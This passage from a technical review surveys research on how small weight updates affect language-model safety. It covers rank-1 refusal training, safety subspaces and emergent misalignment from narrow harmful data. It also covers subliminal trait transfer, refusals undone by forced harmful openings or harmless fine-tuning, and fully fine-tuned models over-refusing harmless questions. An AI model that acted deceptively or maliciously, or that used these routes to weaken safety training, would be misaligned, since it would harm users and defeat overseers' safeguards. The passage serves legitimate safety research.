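Zhou and colleagues proposed a broader idea in 2023, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when ..." (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). Zhou and colleagues had found that 1,000 examples could turn a pre-trained model into a strong instruction follower. "Alignment" here covers all such training, not safety in particular.

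Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program may contain a compressed adapter, some training examples or a prompt. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program with the model but would need a very long one without it.

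For models with 3 to 32 billion weights, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested. Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pre-trained took far longer programs, typically megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training shortened the programs needed by several orders of magnitude. Whether adaptation looks low-dimensional therefore depends on the level of performance required. Even a 151-kilobyte program is 1.2 million bits long, and the compression bound guarantees nothing for a program of that length without more than 400,000 examples. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so none of these figures measures safety.

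Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did test safety. They took base LLaMA2 models and trained only a change to the output layer, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each possible next token. The training signal was the output of the matching chat model. This can change which words the model chooses but not how the earlier layers process the text. These are the results for the model with 7 billion weights, on scales from 0 to 1:

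| Measure | Base model | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful questions | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

On these tests, the new output layer reproduced all of the chat model's safety but only about half of its gain in mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and that the new output layer removed almost all of this early difference. This is consistent with the safety result, because the opening words of a response usually determine whether the model refuses.

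"Superficial" here describes where the change is, not how many numbers it takes, and this model's output layer has about 131 million entries. Learning a format also doesn't automatically make a model safe. When Chen and colleagues trained the base model on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples instead, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

There is also evidence from gradients. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which studies how to restore safety after fine-tuning has damaged it, found that refusal examples produce gradients concentrated in a few directions. The gradient from a single general refusal closely matched the gradient from a whole batch. As in the earlier kernel example of 100 similar English requests, this helps explain why training on a few refusals can have a large effect, but it doesn't show which other requests the model would handle more safely.

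### Refusal training at rank 1

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) provide the most direct test of how small a safety update can be. They were trying to avoid the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows training a reasoning model to refuse.

They started from three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by the same short thought: "I should not answer this question!" They compared five passes of full fine-tuning with ten passes of LoRA, testing the model after every pass. They tested safety on 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with another model as judge, and checked the results on a second collection. They tested reasoning on problems in mathematics, science and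 programming.

Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. Performance fell slightly in some cases, such as the largest model on programming, and improved slightly in others.

On the 14-billion-weight model, they then looked for the smallest update that would do:

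- **Rank:** rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on the mathematics test, and close to the best on the science test.
- **Matrices:** adapters on one of the three MLP matrices in each layer, the up-projection, did as well as adapters on all three, and better on programming.
- **Layers:** adapters on 16 middle layers out of 48 nearly matched adapters on every layer. Early or late layers alone did clearly worse.

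A rank-1 adapter on the up-projections of 16 layers has about 300,000 trained parameters, or 0.002% of the model's total.

Full fine-tuning on the same data produced an update with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers of the largest model. This is low compared with the maximum of 5,120 for the largest matrices, but far above 1. A rank-1 update is enough to produce these refusals, but ordinary supervised training produces a higher-rank update, as it also does on other tasks.

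Some of the loss in reasoning performance was probably due to unnecessary refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming problems unless the prompt format forced them to write code. The LoRA models mostly went on answering harmless questions, even though they were trained on the same data, which contained no harmless requests to discourage refusal. This is some of the best evidence that a restricted update can lead a model to learn a better rule.

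Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate throughout, which weakens the comparison, because Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have done less damage.

Wang and colleagues report that LoRA usually falls short of full fine-tuning on safety. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman in support, although those two found the methods about equal in their experiments. Wang's own results suggest that the rank limit does not cause the shortfall. When the team started a rank-16 adapter from directions already linked to safety, a Gemma model with 9 billion weights responded safely 99.6% of the time, 7.4 percentage points more than after full fine-tuning. As with the high-rank adapters that failed in reinforcement learning, the optimiser can miss a good solution when it starts from a random point.

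### Three theorems about the safety tax

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is a single matrix that maps inputs to outputs, with squared error as the loss. The matrix starts at $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, the perfect solution to a base task that represents reasoning. Fine-tuning then trains it on a new task that represents safety and has the perfect solution $\Theta_{\text{new}}$.

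The theory assumes that the tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions and that inputs for each task contain a little noise in the other directions. A model that always outputs zero has the same error, $C$, on both tasks.

The theorem on full fine-tuning states that, after training to the end,

$$E_{\text{new}} = 0, \qquad E_{\text{base}} \ge C.$$

The model learns the new task perfectly and forgets the base task completely. It forgets because the old weights turn noise in the base task's directions into small errors on the new task, so gradient descent keeps reducing those weights until nothing of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ is left.

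The next theorem gives a lower limit on the new task's error for LoRA of rank $r$:

$$E_{\text{new}} \ge C\left(1 - \frac{r}{\operatorname{sr}(\Theta_{\text{new}})}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{sr}$ is the stable rank. If the new task has a stable rank of 10, a rank-1 adapter leaves at least 90% of the error.

The last theorem covers adapters with enough rank for the new task. Let $r_{\text{new}}$ be the rank of $\Theta_{\text{new}}$. If $r \ge r_{\text{new}}$ and the new task's signal is strong enough compared with its noise, then $E_{\text{new}}$ is close to zero and, apart from a negligible term,

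$$E_{\text{base}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{\operatorname{sr}(\Theta_{\text{base}})}.$$

The damage to the base task is thus at most proportional to the excess rank divided by the base task's stable rank, $\operatorname{sr}(\Theta_{\text{base}})$. The adapter's directions first go to learning the new task, because that reduces the error most. Any spare directions delete the strongest directions of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$. Each can remove at most a share $1/\operatorname{sr}(\Theta_{\text{base}})$ of the matrix's total squared strength, which is the share held by its strongest direction.

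For example, a rank-5 adapter on a rank-1 task has four spare directions. The adapter can cause an error of at most 4% of $C$ if the base task has a stable rank of 100, and at most 50% if it has a stable rank of 8. In simulations, no choice of rank worked well for both tasks when the base task's stable rank was 1.2. Only a narrow range of ranks worked when it was 15.5, and a wide range did when it was 118.5.

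Xue and Mirzasoleiman use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the stable rank of a task's solution, which is a different quantity from $d_{90}$. Their theorems are therefore not evidence that safety has a low $d_{90}$, and a measured $d_{90}$ cannot be substituted into their formulas.

The theory could also explain the stable ranks of 40 to 100. In the model, the update from full fine-tuning is $\Theta_{\text{new}} - \Theta_{\text{base}}$, so it contains both the new skill and the removal of the old one. If the same happens in a real network, much of the measured stable rank could come from damage to other abilities, and the part of the update that produces refusals could still be close to rank 1.

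It is uncertain how closely real networks follow this picture. Real fine-tuning stops after a few passes over limited data, and the reasoning models lost only part of their ability. Nobody has measured the stable rank of reasoning as a task, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer from the complexity of reasoning that it is high.

They checked one prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model with 1.5 billion weights that is not a reasoning model. Following instructions should be a simpler ability than reasoning, with a lower stable rank and less tolerance for excess rank. As predicted, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. But this model was also much smaller than the others, and larger models generally need smaller updates. The next experiments are also hard to reconcile with the theory's explanation, because LoRA worked well on chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

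### Is there a separate safety subspace?

If safety training changed directions that nothing else used, developers could add or protect it without affecting other abilities. Two 2025 papers appear to disagree about whether such a safety subspace exists.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA creates an orthogonal subspace for safety. They trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak attempts paired with safe responses, and tested them on other jailbreaks. The table gives results in percent for two of the models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

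| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

The MMLU score of 9.3% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless questions, so the low score is again partly due to a failure to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. LoRA lowered MMLU more in the third model, Mistral-7B, from 56.8% to 53.4%.

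To explain the difference, they compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original weight matrix. In the matrices with the most overlap, the highest cosine similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Adapters trained on finance and programming overlapped with the original weights more than the safety adapter did, and damaged general performance more. In most layers, the LoRA updates moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did, despite their low rank.

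The low similarity is weaker evidence for a special subspace than it looks. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are almost perpendicular. If the update's eight directions were random, the highest of the 64 cosines for one matrix would be about 0.04, and the highest in the whole model about 0.06. The safety adapter's similarity is not far from what chance would give. The original matrix also responds to inputs in almost every direction, so its eight strongest directions are only a small part of what it does.

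The results also don't show that safety has a particular number of dimensions. When Mou and colleagues raised the LoRA rank, the update used all the available directions.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared safety updates with other updates in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Their candidates for a safety subspace were the strongest directions of the weight change from base model to chat model, and of the change produced by training only on safe responses. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data.

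The candidate directions contained no larger a share of the harmful updates than of the mathematical ones, and no larger a share than random directions did. They had more effect on behaviour, but they affected mathematics as well as safety. In one Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, training on the mixture raised accuracy in mathematics from 47% to 60% and a harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16, on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update in the stronger half of the candidate directions gave 55% and 1.80, while keeping a random half gave 52% and 1.68.

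The pattern was less even in the largest Qwen model. Keeping a quarter of the directions gave 75% in mathematics whether they were candidates or random, but the harmfulness score was 1.56 for the candidates and 1.40 for the random ones. There may be some link to safety, although a difference this small could be noise.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the updates overlapped, and found that the update from safety training overlapped most with the one from mathematics. If there were a safety subspace, the safety update should have overlapped strongly with the update from harmful training, because both would change that subspace, though in opposite ways. They got similar results when they used direct preference optimisation for the safety training.

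The two papers' measurements are compatible because Mou and colleagues compare updates with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with each other. Suppose the original weights respond mainly to the direction (1, 0, 0), the safety update to (0, 1, 0) and a mathematics update to (0, 0.8, 0.6). Both updates are perpendicular to the original weights, as Mou and colleagues would require, but they have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect. Mou and colleagues' own figures also show that updates from full fine-tuning are not separate from the original weights.

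The disagreement is over whether safety is separable. Low overlap with the strongest original directions may help explain why LoRA does little damage, but it doesn't show that the update's directions are specific to safety. In an appendix, Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the part of a LoRA update that lay along the original matrix's strongest directions. The model became less safe, and they had to enlarge the rest of the update to compensate. So some of the safety training worked through directions the model already used heavily.

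Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace in the activations either. In some cases, activations from harmful prompts shared as many strong directions with those from mathematics problems as with those from other harmful prompts. This need not contradict Arditi and colleagues' finding of a refusal direction. If two sets of activations share 99 of their 100 strongest directions, the overlap score is 0.99, but the one direction they don't share could still determine whether the model refuses.

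### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Nearly all this evidence comes from one kind of behaviour, refusing a harmful request in a single exchange. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, saying that they usually require defences beyond fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues included them, but the correct response was still to refuse.

Refusals are well suited to low-dimensional training. The model has to make one decision, usually in its first few words, and can then say much the same thing whatever the request was. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's data, even the thought before each refusal was the same. Rank-1 updates may work as much because the response is so uniform as because harm is a simple concept.

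The results for truthfulness look less simple. In the 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 model, changing the output layer removed all the unsafe answers but gave only two thirds of the chat model's gain in truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA. That test covers facts that people often get wrong and doesn't measure whether a model would deceive a user when it had something to gain.

Behaviour in long tasks differs even more from a refusal. A model working on its own may have to detect, over many steps, that a harmless instruction has led to a harmful action, then stop, report it or find another way. Kutasov and colleagues' staged dilemmas test something closer to this. None of the studies of rank, stable rank or safety subspaces measured how large an update this behaviour requires.

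## Which behaviour a small update teaches

A theory based only on the size of an update cannot predict whether the update teaches a model to refuse or to comply. For any update $\Delta$, the opposite update $-\Delta$ has the same rank, stable rank and distance from the starting weights, and takes at most one more bit to describe. But to first order, it has the opposite effect on every output.

### Broad harm from a narrow update

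Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code the user had not asked for. As Reddy, Abbas and colleagues recount in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the tuned models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. What the model learns from insecure code therefore depends on the code's context.

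*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. With new sets of narrowly harmful data, 99% of the tuned models' answers were coherent, up from 67% in earlier work, and even models with 0.5 billion weights became misaligned. Full fine-tuning produced the same result. The smallest refusal update that Xue and Mirzasoleiman recommended used 16 rank-1 adapters. The models and tasks differ too much to conclude that harmful behaviour needs a smaller update than refusal, but a very small update can make either generalise.

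A small generalisation gap does not protect against harmful behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice. The model behaved harmfully about 95% of the time in that domain, so it had learned its task well. On 44 questions outside the training set, many of them unrelated to careers, about 45% of its answers were harmful. These rates depend partly on who scores the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work in which the measured rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers.

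As with the requests in verse, this training data fits two rules, one to give harmful advice about careers and the other to give harmful advice about everything. Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that a model can learn a narrow rule if training penalises it for departing from its original output probabilities. According to Reddy and colleagues, the same team found that the broad rule is more stable and reaches a lower loss. Ordinary training thus tends to find the broad rule because it is easier to learn, even though it is more harmful. Researchers still disagree about why it is easier.

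### Gradients before and after fine-tuning

If the tangent kernel explains emergent misalignment, the gradients of harmful answers should align more closely with those of insecure code than with those of secure code.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with the original 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They asked two misaligned models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, questions unrelated to code, and kept the answers that another model rated clearly harmful. They compared the gradient of each programming example with the gradients of those answers. To save computing time, they used gradients from only the last four blocks of layers and compressed them heavily.

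The reported measure is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example has a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen secure one. A value of 0.5 means the two kinds of example can't be told apart by their gradients, and a value of 1 means every insecure example scores higher than every secure one.

| Model used for the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
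|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral, 24 billion weights | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, 24 billion weights | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

If the examples are independent, chance would rarely move a score more than about 0.01 from 0.5, so Mistral's 0.431 is a real effect in the wrong direction. Before fine-tuning, the secure code was usually more similar to Mistral's later harmful answers than the insecure code was. A developer who relied on the starting kernel would have been wrong about Mistral and only slightly better than chance about Qwen.

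The clear link in Mistral appeared only after training had changed the gradients. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the global claim that the starting kernel predicts the whole run. The compression could have hidden a signal in the earlier layers. The test also only ranks the examples, whereas the kernel formula adds up the sizes of all their effects. Over 6,000 examples, many small effects could add up to a large one if they had the right sign.

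Gradients from the tuned model come too late to warn of a behaviour, but they can help trace it to the examples that caused it. Paulo and colleagues computed gradients in the model that had become misaligned on career advice, scored each example by its estimated influence on harmful answers, and retrained without a fifth of the data. Removing examples at random left the rate of harmful answers at about 45%. Removing the most influential examples lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55%.

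Training on only a tenth of the data produced larger differences. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the rate by 20 percentage points and the least influential tenth lowered it by 20. Some of the difference probably reflects how well the model learned the narrow task, because models trained on the least influential fifth of the data also gave less harmful career advice. The most influential examples differed between models, as we would expect if an example's effect depends on what the model has already learned.

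It isn't clear how much of this success is due to the kernel. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a formula for the influence of a training example $z$ on a concept such as "evil":

$$I(z) \approx v^\top J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^\top\, g(z).$$

Here $v$ is the concept's direction in the activations, $g(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and each $J$ contains the derivatives of the activations on an input with respect to the weights. The product $J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top$ is a tangent kernel for activations. The paper's simplest method drops the kernel and replaces $g(z)$ with the activations $a(z)$, leaving $v^\top a(z)$, which measures only how strongly the example expresses the concept.

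The simplified methods often did about as well as influence functions, the standard gradient-based method. The simplest took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161. But half of the examples in each data set were harmless, so a method could succeed by recognising harmful content. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, where every example was harmful, a classifier for harmful content predicted the effects of removing examples less well than gradients did.

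### Predicting which prompts are affected

Activations from before fine-tuning have better predicted where harmful behaviour will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour spreads to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training prompts. They tested 12 combinations of models and harmful data sets on 822 real user prompts, chosen because each could be given a harmful answer.

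For each prompt they took the activations $a$ at the last token in the original chat model, and the average activations $\mu$ for the training prompts, and calculated

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \cos(a, \mu).$$

They then fine-tuned the model, had another model rate its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

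This is a real forecast, but it is less precise than it may look from the rank correlation of 0.73. That correlation accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranks of the group averages, and averaging hides differences between prompts in the same group. The researchers chose the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, though many other layers gave similar results. The ratings are also noisy, since the rating model's scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with a human check.

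An experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues gives stronger support because it changes the training data directly. They rewrote data sets to switch the format between requests for advice and requests for code, while keeping the content the same. The test questions were closer in form to requests for advice. Changing the format from advice to code substantially reduced the rate of harmful answers, and the average reduction across their format comparisons was 52.5%. The format of the examples therefore affects how far the harm spreads.

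The results also call into question the popular explanation that fine-tuning switches on a general "evil persona" learned in pre-training. When the original models were instead told to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. In one Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with its own misalignment reduced harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. So different harmful data sets don't always work through the same direction, even within the same base model.

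Distance is a much worse predictor for small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question barely alters its meaning, but it could change the average harmfulness rating by more than 50 points. Across the three models tested, the correlation between distance and these changes was between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the tuned model's ratings on other prompts predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But a developer can fit that direction only after fine-tuning the model and measuring its behaviour.

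*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cited earlier in support of the reply from natural concepts, has a similar limitation. The paper measures the strength of the original models' activations along 150 random directions on up to 1,414 test questions. It fits a regression from these measurements to the tuned model's alignment scores on some of the questions, then predicts the scores on the others. The method needs scores from a model that has already been tuned, so it doesn't forecast the effect of a new data set.

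The regressions explained 22% to 52% of the variation between questions. Their typical error was only 12% to 31% smaller than the error from guessing the average score every time. Some of the remaining variation must come from the training data, because models fine-tuned on different data sets did worst on different questions.

The same study compared how the activations of training and test prompts shifted during fine-tuning. The more directions the two sets of activations shared beforehand, the more similar their shifts were. At a middle layer, a curve fitted to this relationship explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, against 3% with random directions. At the last layer it explained only 26%. The results come from one family of models, trained only with LoRA.

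These measures of similarity help predict which prompts a small update will affect, but the training responses determine which behaviour it teaches. Replacing the developer's 1,000 refusals with helpful answers would not change the distance from the training prompts to a French request.

### Traits passed on through numbers

It can be hard to tell what the data teaches by reading it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines the usual experiment:

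1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats.
2. Have the teacher answer unrelated prompts, for example by continuing sequences of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on those answers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often acquires the teacher's preference even after the researchers remove every explicit reference to the animal.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the result. If a student starts from the same weights as the teacher and trains on the teacher's outputs, then under suitable conditions it moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's update. In the idealised version, the teacher and the student each take one small step.

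Let both start from $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's update be $\Delta_T = -\epsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $L$ is the loss for the trait and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The student then takes a step of size $\eta$ to match one teacher output $h(u)$ on an unrelated input $u$. With squared error, its update is approximately

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\big(\nabla h(u)\cdot\Delta_T\big)\,\nabla h(u).$$

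Taking the dot product with the teacher's update gives

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx \eta\,\big(\nabla h(u)\cdot\Delta_T\big)^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so to first order the student's loss on the trait either falls or stays the same. The input $u$ can be about anything, but if the teacher's update does not change the output on $u$, nothing passes to the student.

In the earlier two-weight model, training on an English harmful request moved the weights by (0.03, 0.04) and raised the refusal score by 0.25. Suppose this model is the teacher and its output on a sequence of numbers has gradient (1, 0). The teacher's update changes that output by 0.03. Training a student to match the new output, with a step size of 1, moves the student's weights by (0.03, 0). This raises its refusal score on the English request by 0.09, even though the student was trained only on numbers.

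The theorem covers only the loss that the teacher trained on, so the student does not necessarily copy the teacher's behaviour on other inputs. The harmless programming question has gradient (4, −3), so the teacher's update leaves its refusal score unchanged. The student's update raises that score by 0.12, more than it raises the score for the harmful request.

The proof depends on shared starting weights, which make the gradients in the two updates match. With different starting weights, the square becomes a product of two different numbers, which can be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the tangent kernel to derive a related result for an experiment on handwritten digits. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to match some unrelated extra outputs of the teacher on random noise, yet the student recognises digits much better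 than chance. In the paper's experiments, this worked only if the two networks started from the same weights.

Language models can sometimes pass on a preference even when they have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues passed on animal preferences through numbers between small models that differed in various ways. The table shows how often a student was more likely to name the target animal than every comparable student whose teacher had no preference. The last column gives the median rise in probability in those cases.

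| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random weights before pre-training, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different random weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The theorem strictly applies only to the first row. In the second row, the models began pre-training with the same weights, but their weights had diverged by the start of fine-tuning because they saw the data in different orders. The guarantee requires shared weights at the start of fine-tuning. Sharing them also makes transfer much stronger, but transfer can happen without it.

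Some of the information is in how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues generated new sequences that kept only these frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. The theorem does not predict these differences, because it gives the sign of a small first step but no minimum size for the effect.

The student can also acquire a broader trait than the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students also became more likely to name colours similar to the preferred one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with a teacher that loves owls cannot show whether the student acquires the love of owls or just the concept of owls. This difference matters for safety because a model that often mentions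 deception is not necessarily deceptive.

Suppose the developer uses another fine-tuned version of the same chat model to write the 1,000 refusals. Even if every refusal is appropriate and the update is small, the new model might acquire some of the other version's traits that are unrelated to refusals. The first-order argument gives a reason to check for this, but we can't use it to predict how strong the effect will be.

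### Refusals a few tokens deep

Refusal training may teach something other than what the developer intended. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma models. It measured how much the two versions' predicted probabilities differed at each token of pre-written harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had mostly taught the models not to begin a harmful answer, and had done much less to stop them from continuing one.

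A refusal opening is enough to make even a base model look safe. Qi and colleagues forced the base models to begin their answers with particular words and measured the share of harmful answers:

| Base model | No forced opening | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 68.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion weights | 85.4% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training therefore only has to make the opening of a refusal more likely. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer could reproduce a chat model's refusals, mainly by changing the first ten or so tokens.

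The weakness appears when an answer does not open with a refusal. As Qi and colleagues forced the chat models to begin with more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Ordinary training does little to teach a model to recover from such an opening. People rarely write examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what follows one.

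First-order theory can partly explain why training finds this solution. In supervised fine-tuning, if the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is $-(1-p)$. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 10%, the derivative is −0.9, while for a later token with a probability of 99% it is −0.01. Most of the gradient therefore comes from the opening of the refusal.

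Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that the base model gives every token after some point in the response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. At the start of safety training, the gradient of the predicted probabilities at those positions is then smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how fast the model's raw scores can change with the weights. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about $0.14\,C$.

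In the Llama models measured, the probabilities rose after the opening, but only to around 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the limit is $C$, which rules out nothing. The derivative for a token with a probability of 0.5 is −0.5, more than half the size of the opening token's −0.9. Real gradients should therefore favour the opening, but less strongly than in the idealised theorem.

Different data or training methods can produce deeper refusals. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which made the models harder to manipulate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training, and the average reduction in log-probability at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers grew from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that their outputs differed from the original model's throughout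 the response on safety prompts, but changed little on general prompts.

In each case, the improvement came from changing the model's behaviour at more points in a harmful answer. Selecting for the smallest change in outputs would favour the shallow refusal, because a shallow refusal fits the ordinary training examples and barely changes later tokens.

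## Whether safety training survives later fine-tuning

Several groups have found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data weakens its refusals, sometimes drastically. A customer could therefore weaken them by fine-tuning the model on help-desk conversations. This is surprising if refusals depend on only a few directions in the weights, as some of the evidence on safety training suggests, because an update for an unrelated task should barely move the weights along those directions.

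### Refusals lost to harmless data

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples, and either amount reduced the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 6–7% to zero. They then fully fine-tuned every model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two general datasets of instructions and responses. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers afterwards.

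| Model and harmless data | No extra safety training | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

Some of this may be due to aggressive training settings. Guo and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the loss of safety to such settings, and the 100 Alpaca examples also cut the first Llama model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. But the matching Qwen model lost less than 5 points on MMLU and still gave unsafe answers 63.6% of the time. LoRA weakened safety far less. After 100 Alpaca examples, the models without extra safety training gave unsafe answers 2.4% of the time for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, though these rates rose to 44.8% and 9.1% after 5,000 examples.

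Fine-tuning had not erased the models' ability to refuse. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples. In the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, starting each answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. We would expect this if refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

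Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages the last layers, which turn the model's recognition of harm into a refusal. Copying the safe model's activations after the final layer into the damaged model recovered 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would restore the refusal no matter which layer the damage started in.

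### Why a random update should miss

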